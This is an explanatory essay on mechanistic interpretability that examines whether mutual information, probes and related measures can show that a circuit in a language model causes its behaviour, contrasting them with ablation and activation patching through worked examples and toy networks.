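# Can Information Measures Show That a Circuit Is the Main Cause of a Model's Behaviour?

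## What the claim says and what evidence it needs

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of machine-learning research that explains a neural network's outputs by describing the computations inside it. Researchers in the field often measure how much information one part of a network carries about a task, then credit that part with the network's performance. Typically, they find that the right answer can be predicted from the activity of an attention head in a language model, and conclude that the head is why the model answers correctly. The measurement shows what an observer could learn from the head's activity, but the conclusion is about what the model would have done if the head had behaved differently, which the measurement alone does not settle.

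### The network and an example task

A transformer language model takes text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each possible next token a score, called a logit. A final step turns the logits into probabilities. Each layer of the model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for each position in the text. The layers share a running total at each position, called the residual stream. An attention head reads the streams at the current and earlier positions, computes a weight for each, and adds a weighted mixture of what it read to the stream at the current position. Feed-forward blocks (MLPs) process one position at a time and add their results to the same stream.

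Because everything enters by addition, the output splits into parts. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the logits, leaving normalisation aside, as

logits = (sum of head outputs + sum of feed-forward outputs + input embedding) × W_U,

where the input embedding is the vector that stands for the last token and W_U is the matrix that converts a stream into scores. Each head therefore has a direct effect on the answer, which one can calculate from its output. It also has indirect effects, through later components that read what it wrote.

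The standard worked example comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They studied GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads each, on unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the person who receives the object, and the task bears the name indirect object identification. The behaviour they set out to explain is a number: the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one, averaged over prompts built from 15 templates. Over 100,000 prompts the average was 3.56, and the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. (A gap of 3.56 makes one name about 35 times as probable as the other.)

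A circuit is a set of components, with the connections between them, proposed as the machinery for a task. The circuit that Wang and colleagues proposed has 26 heads and works mainly in three steps. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice. Others pass this information to the last position, which steers later heads away from "John". A last group, the name mover heads, attends to the remaining name and copies it to the output. A name mover's output strongly favours whichever name it attends to. In a check on copying, the attended name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. An observer could read the answer off such a head, which makes it a natural candidate for the inference. But Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* that knowing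 what information the activations hold does not show how the model extracts it or what it does with it.

### Information in bits

Entropy measures uncertainty. For a variable V that takes the value v with probability p(v),

H(V) = −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v).

If the right answer is "Mary" on half the prompts and "John" on the other half, H(V) is 1 bit. Write H(V | A) for the average uncertainty about V that remains once A is known. Mutual information is the reduction:

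I(V; A) = H(V) − H(V | A).

Conditional mutual information is the further reduction that A brings to someone who already knows B:

I(V; A | B) = H(V | B) − H(V | A, B).

This example uses two invented heads, A and B, and simplifies each one's activity to the name it favours. The table gives the probability of each combination of names over a set of prompts.

| Head A favours | Head B favours | Answer is Mary | Answer is John |
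|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | Mary | 1/4 | 0 |
| Mary | John | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| John | Mary | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| John | John | 0 | 1/4 |

The probability that head A favours Mary and the answer is Mary is 3/8, and the probability that head A favours Mary and the answer is John is 1/8. So when head A favours Mary, the answer is Mary three times in four, and the remaining uncertainty is −(3/4) log₂(3/4) − (1/4) log₂(1/4) = 0.811 bits. The same holds by symmetry when head A favours John. So I(V; A) = 1 − 0.811 = 0.189 bits, even though guessing the name head A favours is right 75% of the time.

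Knowing head B alone also leaves 0.811 bits of uncertainty about the answer. When both heads are known, the answer is certain if they agree, which happens half the time, and either answer is equally likely if they disagree. The remaining uncertainty averages 0.5 bits, so I(V; A | B) = 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits. Head A gives more information once B is known than it does alone, because whether the two agree is itself informative. If B were an exact copy of A, the conditional figure would be zero. A head's score depends on what else the researcher accounts for and on the prompts, since other prompts would give a different table.

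Nothing in the table refers to the model's output. One could cut both heads off from every later layer and each of these figures would stay the same. Mutual information is also symmetric, I(V; A) = I(A; V), so it gives no direction of influence. (Real activations are vectors of many continuous numbers, and researchers have to estimate the quantity, which brings problems of its own.)

Some studies follow the measurement with a test. *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information* (2025) traced mutual information through the step-by-step reasoning of language models and found peaks at tokens such as "Hmm" and "Wait". It then compared how suppressing those tokens and suppressing others affected performance. This test was needed to show whether the tokens matter to the result, because the peaks were found only by observing the model.

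### Altering the network

Ablation removes a component's contribution. The experimenter runs the model on a prompt, replaces the component's activation with a value that holds nothing specific to that prompt, runs the later layers, and measures how much of the behaviour is lost. The crudest replacement is zero. Wang and colleagues instead used the average activation over sentences of the same form with three unrelated names, so that no single name was the right answer. This average keeps the information that a head is outputting a name but removes the information about which name. The choice of replacement affects the result, which complicates tests of necessity.

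Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. Suppose the model reads the sentence above, where John gives the drink, and the experimenter saves the activation of one name mover head. The model then reads a second version in which Mary gives the drink, so that the right answer becomes "John", and the experimenter overwrites the head's activation with the saved one. If the scores shift back towards "Mary", the head passes on something that distinguishes the two sentences and affects the output. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain the advantage over ablation with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Ablating an activation may disrupt any information the model needs from it, including that the text is English. Patching from "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark and holds the rest constant. Copying the original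 activation into the altered run tests whether it is enough to restore the behaviour, while copying the altered activation into the original run tests whether the behaviour depends on the original one.

### Four claims of rising strength

Everyday wording does not distinguish between four claims about a component such as a name mover head. The weakest is that the component carries information about the answer. Researchers can establish this by observation alone, either by finding mutual information above zero between the component's activations and the answer, or by training a separate predictor, called a probe, that recovers the answer from the activations better than chance. Such an answer is usually called "decodable".

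The claim that a model uses information is stronger than the claim that a component carries it, because it means that changing what the component carries changes the output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, separates the two because later layers may never use a property that a probe can find. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a linear probe was applied to a model's final layer on trials where the model had picked the wrong candidate out of about fifty. The probe recovered the right one with an accuracy of 0.739, about 37 times chance. Since the probe has its own fitted weights, this result shows that a suitably trained decoder could extract the answer, which the model evidently failed to do on those trials.

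An intervention can measure the difference. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) took a probe that separates true from false statements in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and broke it down into features, which are directions in activation space that a second network had learned. Ablating features that mattered to both the probe and the model's behaviour flipped up to 27% of the model's outputs. Ablating an equally large set that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and ablating random features flipped 1%. This is one probe on one model, and 27% is the top of a range, but the ordering is what one would expect if much of what a probe detects has little effect on the output.

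The claim that the component is part of the mechanism for the behaviour is stronger still. It means that the component has an identifiable role in a circuit that produces this behaviour. The model might use a head's output on these prompts only because it uses that head on nearly all prompts. A single experiment rarely shows that a component has such a role. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, looks for a pattern of results: patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement circuit preserves it, and the effect carries over to examples that were not used to find the circuit.

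Even a large ablation effect can be misleading as evidence that a circuit is the main cause of a behaviour. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks in five models and found that ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by about as much as ablating a different task's circuit. The circuits shared most of their components when these were attention heads and MLP blocks. When the components were single neurons, only the circuits for closely related tasks overlapped.

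The strongest of the four statements is that the mechanism is the primary cause, meaning that it accounts for more of the behaviour than any rival, by a stated measure and on stated inputs. This is a comparison, so no score for one component alone can establish it. The name movers are a difficult case. They contribute heavily to the answer in the undisturbed model, but when Wang and colleagues ablated all of them at once, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads, eight of which they called backup name movers, took over the copying. Whether the name movers are the primary cause depends on which of several meanings of "primary" one adopts.

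### Pearl's three levels

*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a paper on causal claims in interpretability, sorts such claims into three levels taken from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest level, association, concerns what one variable tells an observer about another while the system runs undisturbed. The next, intervention, concerns what happens when somebody sets a variable. The highest, counterfactuals, concerns what would have happened in a particular past case if something had been different. Evidence from one level does not justify a claim at a higher one.

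Their running example is refusal, where a chat model declines a harmful request. Let y be the outcome (refuses or complies) and h the activations at some layer. A test of association compares p(y | h) with p(y). A test of intervention compares p(y | do(h := h̃)) with p(y), where "do" means that the experimenter has fixed h at the value h̃. The two tests can give different results because the prompt normally determines h. An alarming word in the prompt may produce a certain activation and separately cause a refusal. The activation then predicts the refusal without contributing to it. When the experimenter fixes h, the prompt no longer determines it, so a shared cause in the prompt cannot explain a link between h and y.

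| Level | Question about refusal | What a positive result licenses | What it does not license |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do the activations predict refusal? | Refusal is decodable from this layer | The layer represents or computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does setting the activations change how often the model refuses? | Intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions | This is the refusal mechanism, or the effect will hold for new jailbreaks (prompts written to get round refusals) |
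| Counterfactual | On one prompt where a jailbreak worked, what change would have led to a refusal? | On this run, that change would have caused a refusal | The same change would work on other inputs |

Mutual information measured by observation alone belongs in the top row. It exceeds zero exactly when p(y | h) differs from p(y) for activations that actually occur, so a larger value shows a stronger association but doesn't show what an intervention would do. Patching belongs in the middle row. Joshi and colleagues use the example of head 9.6, a name mover in GPT-2 small. If patching it shifts the answer, we can conclude that intervening on the head changes the behaviour under the tested conditions, but not yet that the head is the mechanism.

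They also looked at how often the wording of published claims goes beyond what the method supports. Of 185 claims from 50 papers, 53.5% could be read as making a stronger causal claim than the method supported, and the average rate among the papers on circuit discovery was 64%. These figures describe wording, and the researchers themselves say they do not measure whether the findings are right. The coding scheme treated "encodes" and "represents" as counterfactual language, which many authors would dispute, and it made no allowance for hedging. A language model made the first round of annotations, under human oversight. When the researchers recoded the claims that rested only on conventional phrasing, the rate dropped to 47%.

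Joshi and colleagues' classification of necessity as counterfactual is more open to argument. Heimersheim and Nanda treat patching from an altered run into a normal one as a test of what the behaviour needs. Joshi and colleagues consider this a practical step in the right direction, but they hold that necessity means the output on this very input would have been different without the component, and that establishing this takes a structural model that specifies what stays fixed. In medicine this is very hard to establish, since nobody can treat the same patient twice from the same starting point. It is easier in a language model, because the weights and the prompt fix the logits, and an experimenter can run the same prompt again with one activation changed. The meaning of "without the component" is still unsettled, because replacing the activation with zero, an average or a value from another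 prompt can give three different answers. Necessity can also be defined as an average over many prompts, the extent to which ablation removes the behaviour. Measuring that needs only interventions, provided the researcher names the replacement.

Uniqueness is a separate problem, and moving up a level does not solve it. Several circuits may respond identically to every intervention an experimenter has tried. The experimenter has then found a circuit that can produce the behaviour but has not ruled out the others. To show that the name movers are the primary cause, an experimenter would have to apply the same interventions, on the same prompts, to the backup heads and any other route to the answer, and compare the sizes of the effects.

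## Measuring how much information a component carries

Researchers usually begin the case for a component by measuring how many bits of information its activations carry, before they intervene on it. They choose a target, the variable that the activations may be informative about, and an estimator, a procedure for estimating the information from a limited set of prompts. Either choice can change which component ranks highest.

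### Choosing the target

In the task with Mary and John, the target could be a feature of the input (such as which name comes first), the correct answer, or the name the model outputs. Suppose the order of the names and the correct answer are independent and each have two equally likely values, and the model gives the wrong name on a random quarter of the prompts. (GPT-2 small does far better.) The table gives the information in bits for three invented heads, each of which carries a different one of these variables exactly.

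| What the head carries | About name order | About the correct answer | About the model's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name order | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct answer | 0 | 1 | 0.189 |
| Model's output | 0 | 0.189 | 1 |

As in the earlier two-head example, the figure of 0.189 arises because knowing one variable lets an observer guess the other correctly three times in four. Someone looking for information about the right answer would pick the head in the middle row, while someone explaining the model's behaviour, including its mistakes, would pick the head in the bottom row. If the model gets every prompt right, the last two columns are identical, so distinguishing these heads requires prompts that it gets wrong.

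Researchers have used all of these targets. *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017) measured each layer of a small network against both the input and the correct label. Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026), in *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, used the model's own prediction as the target and no correct labels, so their figures describe how 26 models reach their answers, right or wrong. Mechanistic Validity's *C01 — Mutual Information*, part of an online guide to testing circuits, also uses the model's output. It says the result shows how much a head contributes to the computation, but lists causal contribution among the things the measure does not establish. The caveat is correct, since the prompt influences both the head and the output.

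### From activations to bits

The simplest estimator sorts activations into bins and counts. Geiger (2020), in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, gives the formula for a target Y and binned activations:

Î(Y; A) = Σ p̂(y, q) log₂ [ p̂(y, q) / (p̂(y) p̂(q)) ],

where q is a bin and each p̂ is a fraction counted in the sample. The result depends heavily on the size of the bins. Geiger illustrates this with 512 data points in four equally common classes, which form separate clusters. Bins that fit the clusters give the correct 2 bits about the class. Very wide bins put nearly all the points together and give about zero. Very narrow bins give each point a bin of its own, which again yields 2 bits, but they would yield 2 bits even if somebody had assigned the classes at random.

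The range the bins cover matters too. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes a scheme whose bins ran from zero to the largest value any unit had reached during training. Because a few values were extreme, most of the activity fell into the first bin.

Reasonable bins can still produce information where there is none. Suppose a head's activity has no relation to a two-way answer, and a researcher sorts it into 100 equally likely bins using 500 prompts. Each bin gets about five. Five coin tosses cannot split evenly, so every such bin seems to favour one answer. For K bins, M classes and N samples, the standard first-order approximation to the average error is

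bias ≈ (K − 1)(M − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits,

which comes to 99 / (1,000 × 0.693), or about 0.14 bits. With so few samples per bin the approximation runs low, and averaging over the possible splits directly gives about 0.17. Head A in the earlier example carried 0.189 bits, so a reading of that size from this set-up would be weak evidence of any dependence. The usual check is to shuffle the answers among the prompts, repeat the calculation many times, and see how much information remains. More data also helps: 50,000 prompts would bring the bias down to about 0.001 bits.

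No realistic amount of data is enough to estimate the information in a whole head by binning. Each head in GPT-2 small computes 64 numbers per position, and dividing the range of each number into just two bins makes 2⁶⁴ cells, about 18 billion billion.

Nearest-neighbour estimators adapt to the data instead. For each prompt, the researcher finds the distance to its k-th closest neighbour, counting two prompts as close only if both their activations and their targets are close. The researcher then counts how many prompts lie within that distance in activation alone (n_a) and in target alone (n_y). The usual formula, from Kraskov and colleagues, is

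Î = ψ(k) + ψ(N) − average of [ψ(n_a + 1) + ψ(n_y + 1)],

where ψ is the digamma function, which is close to a natural logarithm for large numbers. The result is in nats, and one nat is 1.44 bits. If the two variables are strongly related, prompts that are close in one tend to be close in the other, the counts stay small, and the estimate is high. *Mutual Information and Conditional Mean Prediction Error* (2014) describes this as widely regarded as the leading method for continuous data, but also warns that estimating mutual information quickly becomes difficult as the number of dimensions grows. With 64 dimensions and a few thousand prompts, the nearest neighbour may not be much nearer than an average point.

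A trained probe handles long vectors better. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, start from the inequality

I(Y; A) ≥ H(Y) − H_q(Y | A),

where H_q(Y | A) is the probe's cross-entropy, the average of −log₂ of the probability it gives to the true answer. If the answer is a fair coin toss and the probe's cross-entropy is 0.6 bits, the activations carry at least 0.4 bits. The researcher has to measure this on prompts that the probe was not trained on, because a probe can memorise its training set. The main weakness is that the true value may be far higher. The shortfall equals the average divergence between the probe's probabilities and the true ones, and nobody knows the true ones. A poor score can therefore mean a poor probe.

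Other variational bounds, which also turn estimation into a search for the best function, work when the target itself is a long vector. The Donsker–Varadhan bound is

I(X; Y) ≥ (average of f over real pairs) − ln(average of e^f over shuffled pairs),

where a shuffled pair combines the activation from one prompt with the target from another. A network learns the function f that makes the right-hand side as large as possible. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, explain why the last term causes trouble. An event with probability 1/N is missing from N samples at least a quarter of the time. If f reached its maximum F in such an event, the true average of e^f would be at least e^F/N, and its logarithm at least F − ln N. Anyone who wants a bound that is safe against this can therefore claim no more than F − (F − ln N) = ln N.

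### What a limited sample can guarantee

McAllester and Stratos prove that a similar limit applies to any method whose lower bound on mutual information, computed from N samples, is correct at least 99% of the time, whatever distribution the data come from. With 50 or more samples, there is at least a 96% probability that the bound is no higher than 2 ln N + 5 nats. This limit is about 25 bits for 500 prompts and 47 bits for a million.

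Mutual information cannot exceed entropy, so a lower bound on mutual information is also a lower bound on entropy. A sample of N items limits how high that bound can be, for a reason related to the birthday problem. If the items come from a pool of at least a few times N² items, there are probably no repeats, and the sample looks the same however large the pool is. A procedure that has to be right about the smallest such pool therefore cannot report much more than the logarithm of that pool's size, which is roughly 2 ln N.

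This limit matters when the target is the whole prompt or the activations of another layer, but not when it is a two-way answer, which carries at most 1 bit. To guarantee that a component carries at least 100 bits, a researcher would need at least 90 trillion samples. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) expresses the limit as a required sample size that grows exponentially with the information.

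The theorem does not rule out estimates that make assumptions about the data or come without a guarantee. McAllester and Stratos suggest estimating two entropies separately and subtracting one from the other. The result is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the mutual information, but it did better than the variational bounds in their tests on artificial data.

Some researchers give up on bits and use a kernel dependence score, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). Let K be an N × N table of how similar each pair of prompts is in activation, and L the same for the target. Then

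HSIC = trace(K H L H) / (N − 1)²,

where multiplying by H subtracts row or column averages. The score is high when prompts with similar activations also have similar targets. With suitable similarity functions and unlimited data it is zero only if the two are independent, which makes it a useful test of whether there is any dependence at all.

The size of an HSIC score is harder to interpret. A head with twice the HSIC of another does not necessarily carry twice the information. If the similarity function is very broad, all prompts look alike and the score approaches zero. If it is very narrow, each prompt resembles only itself, and the score depends on the targets alone. Multiplying every activation by ten can also change HSIC, but it does not change mutual information.

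### When every layer carries the whole input

All this assumes that the quantity being estimated is meaningful, which is doubtful when the target is the input. A network with fixed weights and no randomness gives the same activations each time it processes the same input, so H(A | X) = 0 and the information the activations carry about the input equals their entropy, H(A).

*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) shows that, in networks whose activation functions always increase, such as tanh, a layer carries infinite information about a continuous input. This is because a real number has unlimited digits and the network can preserve them in tiny variations. With a finite list of inputs, almost every setting of the weights gives different inputs different activations, so each layer carries exactly the entropy of the input. The network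 in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* had 4,096 equally likely inputs, so every layer carried 12 bits about the input throughout training. Yet the estimates made by binning the activations fell during training, and supporters of the information bottleneck, a theory of how networks compress their inputs, interpreted this as compression.

Goldfeld and colleagues showed that the bins were tracking clustering. Activations for inputs of the same class had moved closer together and so ended up in the same bins, but the network had lost no information.

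One remedy is to add random noise to each neuron, which makes very close activations hard to tell apart. In tests on handwritten digits, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 left the number of errors at about 50, while 0.5 raised it to about 2,200. With noise, the information is finite and changes with the weights, but it also changes with the noise level. Another remedy is to store activations at low precision, and *Information Bottleneck* (2021) computes the information exactly in such networks.

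The possible prompts to a language model form a finite list. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with probability one, different prompts give different final states at the last position. The proof assumes smooth components, random initial weights drawn from a continuous distribution, and a finite number of training steps. The distance between two prompts' states is a real-analytic function of the weights (a strong form of smoothness), so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a measure-zero set of weights. One example of weights that give the two prompts different states rules out the first possibility, and gradient descent does not move the weights into that set.

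They also looked for counterexamples. In about 5 billion comparisons among 100,000 prompts, they found no two prompts with the same state in any layer of the models they tested. In a harder test, they took the ten prompts with the closest states and appended every token in the vocabulary to each. This gave more than 343 billion pairs per model, and again no pair had the same state. Their algorithm then recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each from the hidden states of GPT-2 small without error.

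The result is convincing for ordinary prompts, but "lossless" needs qualifying because the theorem assumes exact arithmetic. Llama-3.1-8B's state at each position is 4,096 numbers, or 65,536 bits at 16-bit precision. Specifying one of its roughly 128,000 tokens takes about 17 bits, so specifying a 4,000-token prompt takes about 68,000. There are therefore more such prompts than states, and some prompts must collide, meaning they share a state, even if nearly all of them are gibberish. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) found no collisions in large sets of prompts at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits, but a modest number at 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues found none at 4 bits, but they rounded the weights, not the activations. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) likewise calls language models invertible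 only for the inputs one actually considers. The recovery algorithm also used the states at every position in a layer. Recovering the prompt from the last state alone is possible in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method to future work.

The theorem covers the whole state at the last position, so it does not settle how much information a single head carries. For whole states, though, it makes Shannon's measure much less interesting. Nikolaou and colleagues see the theorem as a sound foundation for probing, since missing information cannot explain a probe's failure. But it also makes a probe's success less impressive. The prompt fixes whether the right answer is "Mary" or "John", so any state that identifies the prompt carries the full bit, whether or not the model has begun to work out the answer. Pimentel and colleagues had already reached this conclusion about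 BERT, an earlier Google language model. Assuming that no two of its embeddings are identical, they proved that the embeddings hold exactly as much information about a grammatical property as the sentence itself. They then asked whether probing was well-founded at all.

### Usable information

One reply is to count only the information that a limited observer could extract. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of intercepted messages in code. In Shannon's sense the messages carry a great deal of information about the enemy's plans, because unlimited computation would break the code, but a reader without the key learns nothing. Their definition restricts the observer to a family 𝒱 of predictors:

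I_𝒱(A → Y) = H_𝒱(Y) − H_𝒱(Y | A),

where H_𝒱(Y | A) is the lowest average of −log₂ f(y | a) that any predictor f in the family can reach, and H_𝒱(Y) is the lowest it can reach without seeing A. If the family includes every possible predictor, the result is ordinary mutual information.

Suppose two neurons each take the value +1 or −1 at random, and the right answer is "Mary" when their product is +1. Together the neurons determine the answer, so they carry 1 bit of information about it. A linear probe can only turn a weighted sum of the two values into a probability, which does no better than guessing here, so the usable information for linear probes is 0 bits. If the next layer computes the product, its activation carries 1 usable bit. Shannon's measure is 1 bit in both layers, so it does not reflect the computation between them. Usable information can therefore rise from one layer to the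 next, which ordinary mutual information with the answer cannot do when each layer depends only on the one before.

Usable information is also easier to estimate. Xu and colleagues prove that, for families of predictors with limited complexity, the estimation error typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of samples. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses a conditional version, which measures how much a component adds to what another variable already provides, for a given family. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) restricts the data instead, and measures how much information an observer can extract after a limited number of examples.

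None of this determines which family of probes is right. A small neural network would find the full bit in the two neurons where a linear probe finds none, so a figure means little unless the researcher names the family. One could choose a family that resembles the model's later layers, but those layers compute one fixed function, which may extract less information than the best function in the family. The model may also fail to use information that a linear probe can extract, as happened in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*.

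### Probes and control tasks

Probes raise a separate worry: the probe may have learned the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed giving it a second task that only the probe could have learned. For part-of-speech tagging, the experimenter assigns each distinct word a random tag and keeps it fixed. A probe can succeed at this only by memorising the tag for each word. Its selectivity is

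selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

They found that simple linear probes were more selective than small neural networks on part-of-speech tagging, at similar accuracy.

Pimentel and colleagues reject the reasoning behind this. If the aim is to estimate mutual information, the best probe gives the tightest lower bound, however complex it is, and learning the task is the same thing as finding the information. For comparison they apply a function c to the activations that throws part of the content away, such as everything except which word it is. The gain,

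I(Y; A) − I(Y; c(A)) = I(Y; A | c(A)),

is what the rest of the activation adds. On part-of-speech tagging, BERT gave higher estimates than the word alone in only five of eleven languages. On a harder grammatical task it did so in all of them, but by at most 12%. The true gain cannot be negative, but an estimate can be, because it is the difference between two estimates with different errors.

The two sides are measuring different things. A large probe shows how much information is present, and a selective one shows that the information can be extracted without much memorising. But selectivity is also a flawed measure. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting the model and found that it scored 74.48% on random tags, only about 20 points below its score on the real task. That made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although other tests suggested the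 opposite. A random tag is still a function of the word, and the activations carry the word, so the control task does not isolate the probe as intended. *Understanding AI from the Inside* takes high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the property, but the prompting result shows that low selectivity does not establish that the representation fails to encode it.

Some recent work designs a control to test for the most likely shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which hidden states from a model's step-by-step reasoning would lead to success when patched into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffled the labels only among states at the same position. Probes trained on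 the real labels scored higher than this control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This rules out position as the whole explanation, but other shortcuts would need their own controls.

### Splitting information between components

A circuit has many components, and the same bit can turn up in several of them. Partial information decomposition divides what two components A and B carry about a target into parts that are redundant (available from either), unique to one of them, or synergistic (available only from both together). Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, set out the accounting, which amounts to these equations:

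I(Y; A) = Red + Unique_A

I(Y; B) = Red + Unique_B

I(Y; A, B) = Red + Unique_A + Unique_B + Syn

In *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*, Halder, Zhang and Dutta (2026) give an example in which the target is three random bits. Component A carries the first bit, the second bit, and a scrambled version of the third. Component B carries the second bit and the key to unscramble the third. The first bit is unique to A, the second is redundant, and the third is synergistic because recovering it requires both components.

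In general, the parts can't be calculated from the equations alone, because there are three equations and four unknowns. One part therefore needs a separate definition. A common choice is to define redundancy as the smaller of I(Y; A) and I(Y; B). Halder and colleagues instead use a definition of unique information from Bertschinger and colleagues. Under this definition, A's unique information is the smallest value of I(Y; A | B) across all joint distributions that keep each component's relation to the target the same but may change how the components relate to each other.

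The definitions agree for the two invented heads in the earlier table, which carry 0.189 bits each and 0.5 bits together: 0.189 bits are redundant, none are unique and 0.311 are synergistic. The definitions can also disagree completely. Suppose one head carries the right name, another independently carries whether the scene is a store or a school, and the target is both facts together. Each head carries 1 bit. Under the smaller-of-the-two rule, the heads have 1 bit of redundant information and 1 bit of synergy, even though they are statistically independent. Under the Bertschinger definition, each has 1 unique bit and they share nothing. The second description seems far more natural here, but Riedl and Rosas report that some of the properties people want from a definition are incompatible, and that no definition is best for every purpose. They say that the smaller-of-the-two rule suits Gaussian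 variables and gives an upper limit on redundancy for others. They also discuss a study of synergy between attention heads that used this rule.

Real networks add practical difficulties. The number of parts grows so fast with the number of components that a full decomposition is infeasible for six or more, and many studies look only at pairs. Activations are also long vectors, so the earlier estimation problems apply here too. Xiu and colleagues had to train networks to estimate the parts, set a threshold for ignoring unconfident predictions, and replace either the image or the text with noise to see what the model would predict from the other alone. Because that last step changes the model's input, their figures are not purely observational.

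The decomposition is still useful for catching mistakes about simpler measures. Mechanistic Validity's *C02 — Conditional Mutual Information* recommends measuring how much information a head adds once the other heads are known, and treats the head's information as fully unique if this equals the amount it carries alone. But the first amount is Unique_A + Syn and the second is Unique_A + Red, so they are equal whenever synergy equals redundancy. In the three-bit example, component A carries 2 bits alone and adds 2 bits once B is known, even though one of the bits it carries is also in B.

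## Why a component can carry information the model does not use

An activation can carry a full bit of information about the answer without affecting it. Two tiny networks are enough to prove this, and the proof covers every possible observational measure.

### Two networks with identical probabilities

Let the input X be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let two components, A and B, each copy it. In the A-network the output Y equals A. In the B-network Y equals B. Whichever network one runs, only two combinations of values ever occur:

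| X | A | B | Y | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |

An observational measure depends only on how often each combination of values occurs. These frequencies are the same in both networks, so any such measure gives both the same value. In both networks, I(Y; A) is 1 bit, I(Y; A | B) is 0, and a partial information decomposition counts the whole bit as redundant. More data would not distinguish the networks, because their samples come from the same distribution.

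Suppose an experimenter flips A and leaves B alone. The output always flips in the A-network and never changes in the B-network. All observational measures agree on the two networks, but the effect of flipping A differs, so no formula built from those measures can give that effect. In the B-network, A is what Mechanistic Validity's *Information-Theoretic Evidence* calls a dead-end branch, a component that receives information from upstream and never passes it on.

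The construction works for models of any size. If the later layers of a language model use the output of an attention head, an experimenter can add a second head with the same inputs and weights, and make the later layers use its output instead. The model still produces the same logits for every prompt, and the original head carries as much information about the answer as before, but the experimenter can now delete it without changing the logits.

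Trained networks probably contain few exact duplicates. If A and B disagree on some prompts, a researcher can check which one the output matches, although the output might instead depend on a third component that agrees with it on those prompts. The proof therefore shows that a component can carry information the model does not use, but only experiments on trained models can show how often this happens.

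### Redundant and synergistic networks

In the OR-network, A and B again copy X, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1. They always agree, so the table above describes this network too. Each component carries the full bit, but setting either one alone to 0 never changes the output, because the other still supplies a 1 whenever X is 1. Setting both to 0 makes the output always 0.

(Flipping A is a different test. When X is 0, flipping A to 1 turns the output to 1 as well, so even in a network this small the result depends on the replacement value.)

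In the XOR-network, A and B are independent fair bits, and the output Y is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. Given A alone, both outputs are still equally likely, so I(Y; A) is 0 bits. Yet flipping either A or B alone flips the output on every run.

| Network | Bits A carries about Y | Bits A adds once B is known | Runs changed by setting A to 0 | Runs changed by flipping A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
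| A-network | 1 | 0 | Half | All |
| B-network | 1 | 0 | None | None |
| OR-network | 1 | 0 | None | Half |
| XOR-network | 0 | 1 | Half | All |

Altering A has the same effects in the A-network and the XOR-network, even though the information figures are reversed. Conditional information would detect A's influence in the XOR-network, but it would give A a score of zero in the A-network, where A alone determines the output.

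### Why knowing the wiring does not help

A common cause can mislead a researcher even when it is visible. Epidemiologists face confounding because they cannot see every cause of a disease, but it can also affect a researcher who has every weight of a network and can record every activation. In the B-network, A predicts the output because X sets both A and B. The researcher could see this in the wiring diagram, but the mutual information calculation uses only the values of A and Y.

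The diagram can be put to use. In Pearl's framework, if X is the only common cause of A and Y, one can estimate the effect of A by comparing runs that have the same X and different values of A:

p(y | do(a)) = Σ p(y | a, x) p(x), summed over the values of x.

No such runs exist here, because X determines A. The formula requires the frequency of each output when X is 1 and A is 0, and that combination never occurs. The same problem arises in language models. The prompt determines every activation, so holding the whole prompt constant leaves nothing to compare. Holding only part of it constant allows some variation, but the parts of the prompt that vary may affect the answer by other routes.

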